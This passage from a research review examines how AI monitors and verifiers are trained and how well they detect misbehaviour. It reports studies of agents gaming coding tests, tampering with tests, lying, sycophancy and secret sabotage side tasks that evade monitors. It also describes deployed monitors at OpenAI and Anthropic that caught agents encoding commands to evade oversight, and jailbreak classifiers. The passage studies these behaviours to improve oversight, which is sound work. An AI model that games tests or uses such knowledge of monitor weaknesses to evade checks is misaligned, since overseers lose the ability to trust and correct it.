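*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared behavior labels with success labels on 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. In some runs the agent could edit the tests, and in others it could only read them. GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as a weakened test or a program that printed memorized answers. Behavior labels counted every shortcut as positive, while success labels counted a shortcut as positive only if the program passed the visible tests and failed a hidden set.

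The labels also differ for runs like Gemini's, described earlier, in which an agent tampers with the tests but writes a correct program. Such a run is bad under the behavior label and harmless under the success label.

Most of the monitors were small classifiers that read a language model's internal states. The table shows their AUROC when agents could edit the tests, along with that of CodeBERT, a small language model for code. Jiang, Li and colleagues calculated AUROC for each programming problem and averaged the results, so a monitor could not score well just by recognizing problems that often led to cheating.

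| Monitor | Finding any shortcut: behavior labels | Finding any shortcut: success labels | Finding successful shortcuts: behavior labels | Finding successful shortcuts: success labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's states, averaged over tokens | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.752 | 0.987 |
| Agent's states, most suspicious tokens | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.721 | 0.968 |
| States from rereading the final files | 0.998 | 0.133 | 0.819 | 0.927 |
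| States after a question about honesty | 0.990 | 0.149 | 0.815 | 0.882 |
| Fine-tuned CodeBERT | 0.981 | 0.252 | 0.756 | 0.737 |

Monitors trained on success labels were usually much worse than guessing at finding shortcuts in general. An AUROC of 0.133 means the monitor rated a random honest run as more suspicious than a random run with a shortcut about 87% of the time. Monitors trained on behavior labels did very well at this task. They did less well at picking out successful shortcuts, partly because that test counted failed shortcuts as negatives and these monitors had learned to flag them. The figures for successful shortcuts are also less reliable, because there were only 333 such runs and 80% of them came from three problems.

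The training data explains much of the difference. With editable tests, 11,003 training runs contained a shortcut, but only 294 of these counted as successes, so the success labels marked about 97% of the shortcuts as negative examples. With read-only tests, 79% of the shortcuts succeeded, so the two kinds of label mostly agreed and the choice between them mattered less. Behavior labels improved AUROC for separating failed shortcuts from honest failures by 0.05 to 0.15 in four of the monitors and by less than 0.01 in two others.

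Nearly all the successful shortcuts in the full training set came from runs with read-only tests, so monitors trained on success labels had few positive examples of test tampering. To check whether this caused the problem, Jiang, Li and colleagues trained new monitors only on runs with editable tests, using 294 positive examples for each kind of label. The difference between the two kinds of label remained. A monitor of the agent's states scored 0.94 with behavior labels and 0.44 with success labels. A monitor that used the question about honesty scored 0.99 with behavior labels and 0.18 with success labels.

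Leaving failed shortcuts out of the training data, instead of labeling them harmless, helped only partly, raising the scores with success labels to 0.51 and 0.65. Failed attempts may also be missing from the agent transcripts that Martin and Roger used, because Storf and colleagues had excluded runs in which the agent did not complete its assigned side task (about 49% of the runs with one). Martin and Roger's results therefore provide little evidence about how well their monitors would catch failed sabotage.

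### Can a test of success detect cheating?

Jiang, Li and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict only whether a run would pass the visible tests. This is the closest any of these studies comes to an overseer trained on the task alone. The table shows how well such a classifier would find shortcuts if a developer used it as a verifier and treated predicted failures as suspicious. The figures were calculated by reversing the AUROCs in the paper.

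| States used | Failed shortcuts vs. honest failures | Successful shortcuts vs. honest passes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's states | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| States after a question about honesty | 0.89 | 0.29 |

The verifier would find many of the shortcuts that failed, but would be little better than guessing, or much worse, at finding those that passed. Developers most need a monitor for the passing runs, because an ordinary test would already reject the others. This supports the earlier prediction that learning to judge results does not reliably teach an overseer to judge conduct. The evidence is limited, though, because only 17 problems had both honest and dishonest passes, and the classifiers were small. Training a whole language model on the task could have different effects.

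### How well do trained monitors handle other runs?

Shortcuts were common in this dataset because the agents' prompts encouraged them. When the tests were editable, the prompt required the agent to make them pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". Jiang, Li and colleagues therefore tested the monitors on 4,000 further runs with read-only tests and a neutral prompt. Only 37 of these runs (0.9%) contained a shortcut. Without retraining, one monitor caught about 27 of the 37 and wrongly flagged about 4 of the 3,963 honest runs, so most of its flags were correct even though shortcuts were rare.

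New kinds of cheating were harder to detect. When the researchers left one kind of shortcut out of the training data, the monitors still detected it with an AUROC of 0.99 if it was in the program itself, but the AUROC fell to between 0.76 and 0.82 for test tampering. Results on a different set of programming problems depended on how the monitor combined evidence from different tokens. One version scored 0.917, while the version that had looked best during development scored only 0.634.

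A prompted monitor's performance also varied with the kind of shortcut. Qwen3-8B, which had no detection training, received the problem, the original tests and the agent's final files, and answered whether the agent had taken a shortcut. Its AUROC was 0.995 when the tests were read-only and 0.672 when the agent could edit them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 6% of the shortcuts in runs with editable tests, while a simple classifier trained on 22 features of the code and tests caught 93%.

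These results suggest that detection training is most valuable for misbehavior that a prompted model tends to miss. The model needed no training to recognize programs that printed memorized answers. But the experiment used only one prompt, and Storf and colleagues' results with Kimi K2.6 show that the choice of prompt can matter a lot. A developer should test each important kind of misbehavior separately, because an average over both environments would hide the monitor's weakness on test tampering.

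### Training a model to answer questions about itself

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests a less direct form of detection training. It adds an observer role to Qwen3.6-27B, which also acts as the assistant. The observer answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. Because the two roles share weights, the observer can draw on the internal computation that produced the assistant's response, which a separate monitor can't access.

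The researchers trained the observer on about 25,000 examples of each of two tasks. In the first, it saw a user's prompt and predicted features of the assistant's response. In the second, the assistant had secret instructions to adopt a trait, such as a persona or tone, and the observer answered questions about the response without seeing those instructions. Most of this training was unrelated to misbehavior, although some traits involved deliberate dishonesty and some questions concerned truthfulness or manipulation.

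The main tests covered kinds of behavior outside this training data.

| Test | What the observer had to detect | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The assistant changed its moral judgment to match the user's | 1,500 |
| Lies under pressure | It gave a different answer when the user stated a harmful purpose | 146 |
| Reward hacking | It proposed a step that would game a coding test | 40 |
| Invented code runs | It claimed to have run code when it had not | 200 |
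| Denial of being an AI | It claimed to be human | 200 |
| Value leakage | Irrelevant consequences, such as a donation to charity, shifted its numerical estimates | 262 |

The test of lies under pressure separates misbehavior from ordinary error especially well. The researchers first asked each question without the harmful purpose and kept only the questions the assistant answered consistently. They labeled a later answer a lie if it differed from the original. If the assistant was mistaken about the chemistry and gave the same wrong answer both times, they labeled the answer "truthful".

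The observer had an average AUROC of 0.907. Training the assistant to be generally honest and then asking it about its behavior gave 0.864, or 0.884 with an extra prompt that encouraged honesty. A larger model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.828 using only the transcript, and asking the original assistant about its own behavior gave 0.776. The average combines the two tests of false claims and gives the reward-hacking test as much weight as the far larger sycophancy test. The reward-hacking test has only 20 reward hacks, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the average by 0.01.

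The two training tasks seem to have complemented each other, which is rare for oversight objectives. Training on an equal mix gave 0.907, compared with 0.878 for predicting responses alone and 0.890 for questions about hidden traits alone. The differences are modest, however, and the benefit may come from more varied data.

Predicting the assistant's behavior well did not guarantee good detection of misbehavior. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states, correctly predicted features of the assistant's responses 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the observer, but averaged only 0.796 on the misbehavior tests. The activation oracle and the observer had different training and received different information, so this is only indirect evidence that a model can have one skill without the other.

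### Shared weights and separate roles

Sharing weights with the assistant may have helped the observer. The researchers trained two larger models from other families on the same questions and answers about Qwen3.6-27B, and both averaged below 0.7. However, these models may have been worse monitors to begin with. Comparing their scores before and after training would show whether they learned anything useful from the data.

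Giving the observer a separate role also seems to have helped. When the researchers trained the assistant to answer the same questions about itself in the first person, it averaged 0.877, 0.03 less than the observer. The assistant's role had long been trained to please users, while the observer's role was new and rewarded only accuracy. However, the observer also had a short extra training stage on examples in the tagged answer format, which could have given it a small advantage on tests that used the same format.

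Reasoning helped the monitors of agents but not the observer. Before reinforcement learning, the observer had an AUROC of 0.719 when it reasoned first. Rewarding accurate predictions about the assistant raised this to 0.823, still well below its score without reasoning. The researchers suspect the gap arises because a stated percentage is a cruder measure than the probability of a one-word answer. But Martin and Roger also used stated scores, and their monitors did better with reasoning. Another possible reason is that an agent's transcript contains many actions to reason through, while a brief sycophantic answer may contain no visible evidence.

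Adding the observer had little effect on the assistant's general ability. To preserve that ability, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* alternated the new training with steps that kept the assistant's output probabilities close to those of the original model. When the assistant answered without reasoning, its accuracy fell by 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro and rose by 5.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With reasoning, its accuracy rose by 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro and fell by 1.5 on GPQA Diamond. The paper does not test agentic work, such as fixing bugs in a large software project, so it could have missed small declines there.

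The training also changed how easily other methods could monitor the assistant. When the researchers generated new test cases with the trained assistant, asking it about its behavior detected misbehavior with an average AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776. The other monitoring methods also improved on average, but most got worse on reward hacking and on the two tests of false claims. GLM-5.3, which reads only the transcript, improved only from 0.828 to 0.848, so the misbehavior becoming more obvious probably explains only part of the gain. The assistant may have learned to report its behavior more accurately through the weights it shares with the observer, but the training may also have made its internal states easier to interpret.

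## Comparisons across models: does task skill predict detection?

Training experiments are expensive, so most cover only a few small models. Researchers can cover many more by measuring how well existing models solve problems and detect errors, then checking whether the two abilities are correlated. Two such comparisons from 2025 measured how well models detect wrong answers. Several from 2026 measured how well they detect misbehavior, but few related this to general capability.

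### Do better solvers make better verifiers?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine datasets, which included math, science and common-sense questions and puzzles such as Sudoku. Its main correlations cover 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved the problems and then judged solutions from itself, other models in its family and models from other families.

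The paper treats "correct" as the positive verdict, so its false positives are missed errors (wrong solutions that the verifier accepted) and its false negatives are false alarms (correct solutions that it rejected).

Verifiers that solved more problems themselves tended to judge solutions more accurately. But the better solvers also accepted more of the wrong solutions written by themselves or by models in the same family, and only slightly fewer of those written by models in other families. Larger models consistently raised fewer false alarms, while their rate of missed errors varied irregularly and often increased with size.

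One verifier can be more accurate than another and still miss more errors. Suppose two verifiers judge 50 right and 50 wrong solutions. The smaller accepts 30 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so 65% of its verdicts are correct. The larger accepts 48 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, so 78% of its verdicts are correct, but it misses 40% of the errors instead of 30%. A developer who wants to catch errors might therefore prefer the smaller one, while a developer who wants a pool of mostly correct solutions would still prefer the larger, because 71% of the solutions it accepts are right, compared with 67% for the smaller.

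Lu and colleagues focus on the first use. They define verifier gain as the share of accepted solutions that are right, minus the share of all the solver's solutions that are right. In the example, the gains are 17 and 21 points. Gains were largest when the solver came from a different model family than the verifier, and smallest when models judged their own work. Better solvers did not gain more from judging their own work. This may be partly because a solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points.

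The more a verifier's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted, both within and across model families. This is a reason to choose an overseer from a different family, even if a model from the solver's own family is better at the task.

### Errors by stronger models are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge solutions written by the same 15 models. The problems came from 12 benchmarks in math, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. They chose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions where they could, and averaged each verifier's accuracy on right solutions with its accuracy on wrong ones, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

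Averaged over all problems, verification accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own solving ability. On problems that the 15 models solved 40% to 50% of the time, the correlation was above 0.9. But on hard problems, which they solved 10% to 30% of the time, accuracy in math leveled off at around 65%, and in the other two areas it did not improve with solving ability.

The link exists partly because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. If the verifier's answer is wrong, it may reject a correct solution. On hard problems, Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the false alarms. Better solvers should make fewer such mistakes, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that larger models raise fewer false alarms. Comparing answers does little to detect misbehavior that leaves the answer correct.

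The strength of the model that wrote a solution greatly affected whether verifiers noticed its errors. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of errors the models make. Weak models often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a verifier can detect without solving the problem. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looks sound. When the researchers used another language model to check for surface errors, it found fewer in stronger models' solutions.

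Similarity could explain part of the drop to 17%, since Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer. It can't easily explain the whole pattern, because in all three areas nearly every verifier caught fewer errors from stronger models.

A better verifier may therefore add little when the solver is strong. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters for math solutions. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the solvers got stronger, and with strong solvers neither filter raised the share of correct solutions by more than about 10 percentage points. Developers should test an overseer on errors made by the system it will watch, because it could score much higher on a weaker system's errors.

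### How a model can catch its own mistakes without new training

Even if strong models' errors are hard to catch, a model can often improve on its own first answer by writing several and choosing among them. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) call the difference in quality between a model's selected answer and a single answer the solver–verifier gap. They found that the selected answer was usually better in several Phi and Llama models.

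This is weaker evidence of error detection than the name suggests. The selection method first drops answers that the model scored low, then picks the remaining answer that the model was most likely to write, adjusted for length. The second step could help a model even if its scores were useless, because its most confident answers are often its best. The experiment did not measure how many wrong answers the model recognized.

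Sun and colleagues also trained models on their own selected answers and described what happened with a simple model. It measures quality by uncertainty, the negative log-probability of an answer, so lower is better. If G is the uncertainty of a single answer minus that of the selected one, then at each moment

single answer's uncertainty falls at the rate α(kG − b)

selected answer's uncertainty falls at the rate β(kG − b)

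where k and b are constants and α is larger than β, so single answers improve faster. The gap therefore shrinks toward b/k, and its distance from that limit decays as e^(−k(α−β)t), where t counts passes through the training data. In a 1-billion-parameter model with no specialized math training, the fitted decay rate was 0.244 per pass, so that distance halved about every three passes.

These equations fit the measured curves well, but Sun and colleagues chose them by analogy with potential energy rather than deriving them from how neural networks learn. The narrowing gap suggests that this kind of task training improves solving more than it improves selection. After training, the model therefore has less to gain from checking its own work.

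*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and longer tasks, such as writing financial reports from a folder of files. Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task ten times, and the same model then checked the attempts. One copy investigated claims that differed between attempts, and another looked for errors in claims that the attempts shared. The checking copies had no reference answers and no extra training.

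After choosing an attempt and revising it, the models scored 6.2 and 6.4 points higher on average than with a single attempt. Zhang, Han and colleagues give four reasons why a model can catch errors that it made itself:

- Several attempts reveal alternatives that a single attempt would not have considered.
- The checker can concentrate on one claim instead of the whole task.
- It can look up a source or redo a calculation to test that claim.
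- It has written instructions about common mistakes, which the paper calls skills.

The experiments support some of these reasons. Choosing an attempt without revising it gained 4.4 points with Gemini and 4.1 with Claude. A checker with the same files and tools, but without the two investigations or the written skills, gained only about half as much. On one benchmark, choosing among Claude's attempts gained 6.1 points when their answers differed and only 0.6 when all ten agreed.

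When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was still wrong 34% of the time. In about 70% of the shared errors that the checker missed, it had tested an earlier, correct step instead of the later one that contained the mistake. We would expect this weakness when the solver and the checker have the same tendencies.

Written skills can add a detection objective without changing the model's weights, so they cannot cause the kind of interference that joint training can. Starting with no skills, Claude wrote new ones after reading about its failures on practice tasks, and the researchers kept those that did not lower scores in development tests. These skills raised scores on unseen tasks by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another. But they covered revising as well as checking, so the gains may not come from better detection alone, and the errors were all ordinary mistakes rather than misbehavior.

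### Does the trend hold for misbehavior?

The most direct comparison is in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). METR, a research organization that tests what AI agents can do, told agents to complete one task and secretly carry out another, such as installing software with a known security flaw. A monitor that knew only about the first task then estimated the probability that the agent had done anything else. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs.

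They measured general capability by time horizon, which is roughly how long a software task can take a human before a model usually fails at it. Monitors with longer time horizons caught more side tasks. Agents with longer time horizons were better at avoiding detection, at least when the monitors couldn't read their private reasoning. The ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's helped predict whether a side task would go unnoticed. Detecting wrong answers likewise gets easier with a more capable overseer and harder with a more capable system.

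The evidence is preliminary. METR used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and each threshold depended on about six innocent runs, so some estimates were very uncertain. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read 23% of the transcripts because they were too long, and METR scored each of these as having zero probability of misbehavior. This makes the least capable monitor look weaker than it is, although most of the unread transcripts included the agent's reasoning, which METR left out of its main comparison.

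Monitors at different levels of capability failed in different ways. GPT-4 Turbo overlooked an agent that downloaded and ran a tool for finding security holes. In another run, GPT-4o detected the same tool but treated it as possibly part of the assigned task. GPT-5 caught nearly all the obvious side tasks and mostly missed those that left little trace, such as a short answer in a notes file. But it also missed an agent that kept checking whether a strange phrase was in its notes, which METR thought a person would probably find suspicious.

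*Back to Basics* (2026) also distinguishes overlooking an action from explaining it away. It gave six monitors hints about potentially suspicious actions. With hints, a much smaller share of the failures came from not considering the harmful behavior at all, and this share approached zero in the more capable models. Most of the remaining failures came from how the monitors interpreted what they had seen. General capability may therefore help a monitor follow a transcript more than it helps the monitor decide what is acceptable, which is what theory predicts for task training.

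Other comparisons show that a larger or newer model is not always a better monitor, though they do not plot detection against general capability. *AutoMonitor-Bench* tested 22 models on pairs of good and bad responses. Models that missed less misbehavior tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two error rates was −0.54). Llama 3.1 flagged too many good responses at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

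Some of these tests separate misbehavior from ordinary error. *AutoMonitor-Bench* collected examples of sycophancy by keeping only cases where a model first answered correctly, then switched to a wrong answer suggested by a cue in the prompt. Monitors missed many of these cases and raised few false alarms. They were much better at finding open violations of safety rules.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) compared six models on about 5,000 examples of reward hacking and honest work. None had extra training for the test. AUROC ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.936, higher than its smaller relative, Scout, at 0.890. The ranking depended on the kind of misbehavior. When the misbehavior was tampering with the reward code, Scout was right 98% of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 58%. When it was manipulating the test environment, GPT-5 Nano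 led with 79%, compared with 54% for Scout, though there were at most 43 such cases.

GPT-5 Nano's weakness was partly due to the standard threshold, at which it flagged 35% of honest responses. Removing the written reasoning from the transcripts that the detectors read raised AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849 for one small Qwen model but lowered it from 0.977 to 0.950 for a stronger one. Comparing models on only one input format could therefore give a misleading estimate of how much capability matters.

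The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts of agents using tools than on the other examples. Quan and colleagues point out that these transcripts differed in several ways, including length and the kinds of misbehavior, so length alone may not be the cause.

Some of these transcripts come from TRACE, a collection of 517 coding sessions from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). In the paper's tests of six leading models from January 2026, GPT-5.2 did best, but it scored only 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The score is the average of the F1 scores for honest and dishonest sessions, so random guessing would score about 50% on an even mix. The models had more trouble with reward hacks that depended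 on the meaning of the work than with those that depended on its form, while people did well on both. Newer models may do better, but in these tests strong coding skill did not guarantee skill at recognizing cheating in code.

Detection may not be a single skill. *AutoMonitor-Bench* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to recognize safety violations in code. Its miss rate for these violations fell from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But its miss rate for cases in which a model had gamed a coding task rose from 49% to 86%. Training on the full range of data also left it worse at detecting gaming than it was originally, with a miss rate of 70%. If training on one kind of misbehavior can hurt the detection of another, we shouldn't expect one measure of general capability to predict how well a model detects every kind.

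### What a correlation cannot show

Models that are better at tasks usually also differ from weaker ones in size, pretraining data and post-training, and any of these differences could improve detection. Suppose a small model solves 30% of problems and detects 60% of errors, while a large one solves 60% and detects 75%. Suppose task training then raises each model's solve rate by 15 percentage points and leaves its detection rate unchanged. The table shows both models before and after task training.

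| Model | Solving | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 60% |
| Small, with task training | 45% | 60% |
| Large | 60% | 75% |
| Large, with task training | 75% | 75% |

The correlation between solving and detection is 0.89, even though task training did not improve detection. The strong correlations Zhou and colleagues found are therefore compatible with Chen and colleagues' controlled test, where practice at solving did not improve checking in the two smaller models. A correlation between task skill and detecting wrong answers also may not extend to detecting misconduct. Classifiers trained to predict whether a program would pass its tests were poor at finding shortcuts that passed them.

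*Interactive Monitoring* (2026) acknowledges this problem in a study of monitors that question agents as they work. Questions from Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3 Flash reduced side-task completion more than questions from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores much lower on an index of general capability. But the monitors chose their own questions and asked them at different rates, and the paper says the comparison does not identify a causal effect of capability. The study also measured how often agents completed side tasks, not how often monitors detected them.

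Post-training can also include practice at detection. Shao and colleagues rewarded their proof writer partly for grading its own proofs accurately. In a comparison of finished models, the effect of that training would look like evidence that good solvers are naturally good checkers. Even without a reward for checking, reasoning models may learn to check their work while they solve problems. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases don't prove that a model found any errors, but they suggest that the strongest solvers had also practiced checking the most.

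Comparing the same model before and after post-training removes differences in size and pretraining. When Lu and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, post-training made the models better at solving problems and much better at judging solutions from other model families, especially in Qwen3. It also made them accept more of their own wrong solutions, but their remaining errors were probably harder to spot, so their judgment may not have gotten worse. The improvement on other models' solutions is better evidence that post-training helps detection. Part of that improvement may come from learning to answer in the required format, though, since models without post-training follow instructions less reliably.

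## What developers deploy and propose

Developers have to choose overseers before anyone has run controlled comparisons to show which training works best. OpenAI and Anthropic monitor agents mostly by prompting general-purpose models. They also train dedicated classifiers to block dangerous content, such as instructions for making chemical weapons.

### Prompting a general model to watch agents

In 2026 OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time. The monitor read everything the agent had read, done and written, including its private reasoning, and people reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. The monitor caught agents encoding commands to evade monitors and calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. It had not found sabotage or scheming, but a scheming model might not report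 its own copies, so OpenAI also used older models as monitors.

Anthropic gives its Claude Code monitor, a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the monitor missed more overeager actions. Giving it only the agent's commands produced the lowest miss rate, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

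In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good. In theory, task skill should help less with judging consent than with any other part of monitoring. Training on labeled examples of consent might help, but Anthropic doesn't report trying it.

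Giving a monitor better information did help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving its monitor more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the updated monitor caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

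OpenAI's Auto-review, the separate agent that approves or denies risky actions by Codex, is also a prompted general model, GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, it denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Since users sometimes approve commands they don't understand, it may have been right to deny some of the other 0.9%. Auto-review reads only requests to act outside the sandbox, a restricted environment in which Codex can work freely. It can therefore miss misbehavior inside the sandbox, and a scheming agent could write a request that looks harmless.

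Trębacz and colleagues also report that more powerful models are better at recognizing risks and inferring what the user intended. If so, developers can improve a prompted monitor by switching to a newer model, without collecting examples of misbehavior.

### Training a classifier for one kind of harm

Anthropic chose trained classifiers over prompted ones to defend against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give harmful information despite its safety training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. Language models used it to generate harmful and harmless examples, and the researchers fine-tuned one classifier to judge prompts and another to judge responses. They had first tried prompted classifiers, but fine-tuning made it easier to fix weaknesses systematically,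 and a specialized model could be smaller and cheaper.

The response classifier has to stop a harmful answer while the main model is still writing it. At each token, it predicts whether the complete response will be harmful. Its loss is

λ × (loss for predicting the next token) + (sum of the harm-prediction losses at every token)

The first term is an auxiliary loss for regularization, like the text-writing loss in the reward model of Yang and colleagues.

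With these classifiers, a Claude model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The approach depends on developers being able to describe the harm in advance, which is easier for chemical weapons than for everything an agent might do wrong.

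### Reusing the main model's layers

A separate classifier has to process text that the main model has already processed. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to avoid this duplication. Both used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons.

One method is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the main model's activations and turns it into a harm score. Training changes only the weights in that sum. The best probes scored every token and used the highest moving average of those scores, so a short dangerous passage in a long prompt would still stand out.

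The other method retrains a copy of the main model's last layer for use as a classifier. The classifier shares all the earlier layers with the main model, which keeps its original last layer. A question about biological harm follows the prompt, and the classifier completes the answer with "harmful" or "not".

Retraining one layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much computation as the main model. The probe added almost no computation and performed between separate classifiers that used 2% and 9%. Retraining up to 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

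In these designs, the classifier uses features the main model learned for other work, without changing them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered training the main model to classify, but warned that this could harm its performance, make the classifier harder to update and complicate an already complex training process. Training a classifier that branches off the main model can neither harm nor improve the main model's performance.

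The shared features seem to help detection. The partly retrained classifiers did as well on the test of unfamiliar jailbreaks as fully trained ones that had a much lower loss on data like the training examples. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that features from a larger model generalize better. The result is indirect evidence that general training helps detection, although the comparison also reflects the model's size.

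They didn't test attacks designed to fool these classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested attacks designed to fool a system that includes a probe. They paid people to look for jailbreaks in four systems and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Compute is given relative to the first system.

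| System | Compute | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

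Reading the prompt and response together helps catch coded answers. If a user tells the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", the response may look harmless on its own. The researchers reused their prompt classifier for this, without special training on responses.

The probe's training labels covered whole exchanges, so a harmful exchange could begin with many harmless tokens labeled "harmful". To keep the probe from learning to flag these harmless openings, the loss weights each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's smoothed score. A token with a score of 2 therefore has about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −4.

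In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the decision depends on a weighted average of both scores. This combination caught more jailbreaks than the two external classifiers together. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the larger classifier made more independent errors. Both had trained on the same kind of data, so an overseer can apparently gain from using different features even without a new objective.

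The reduction in compute is large and clear. Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1%, down from 23.7%. The evidence for better security is weaker because it rests on so few successful attacks. If the final system were only as secure as the third one in the table, we would expect about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and we would find one or none about half the time.

Anthropic also describes an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05% with the new system. The new system's refusal rate is about a third lower than that of the separate classifiers in the table, but higher than the rates of the two intermediate systems.

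### Training on many written policies

A classifier for one kind of harm needs retraining when the rules change. An alternative is to train a model to apply rules given in the prompt. Meta's Llama Guard models take a list of harm categories as input along with the conversation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a policy written by the developer and reason about it before labeling the content. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers such policies as ready-made prompts.

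OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which the gpt-oss-safeguard models are based. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward the tool for matching experts' judgments under written policies. Martin and Roger found that monitors trained on a single question kept applying that training after the question changed. Varying the policy during training should make this less likely.

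OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) also reports scores for the original models, so we can see what changed after the extra training. In the first test, a model had to apply several policies at once and get every label right.

| Test | 120b: before | 120b: after | 20b: before | 20b: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying several policies | 32.5% | 46.3% | 32.1% | 43.6% |
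| Recognizing toxic chat messages (F1) | 76.7 | 79.3 | 75.9 | 79.9 |
| General knowledge in 14 languages | 81.3% | 80.9% | 75.7% | 76.8% |
| Resisting a user's attempt to override instructions | 78.0% | 72.8% | 63.9% | 51.2% |
| Not saying a phrase the developer had banned | 90.9% | 78.9% | 66.1% | 43.9% |

Training on policies clearly improved policy labeling and left general knowledge almost unchanged. But both models got worse at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and the decline was larger in the smaller model. This would fit the theory that interference is worse when capacity is limited, but OpenAI says it doesn't know the cause, and other parts of the training could be responsible. The tests used the models as chat assistants, which isn't their intended use, but a similar weakness could matter when they label content that contains instructions.

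On the several-policies test, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model matched GPT-5 Thinking, a leading general model that scored 43.2%. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. But GPT-5 Thinking did slightly better than both gpt-oss-safeguard models on toxic messages. All these tests measured how well models judged whether text broke a content policy, not whether an agent misbehaved.

Flexible policies also have drawbacks. In some launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it sends Safety Reasoner only the content that small classifiers pick out as relevant. OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

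### A model trained for oversight in general

Transluce, a research organization co-founded by Jacob Steinhardt, proposes a much broader detection objective in *Foundation Models for Oversight*. The overseer would learn to predict the results of experiments on another model, called the subject.

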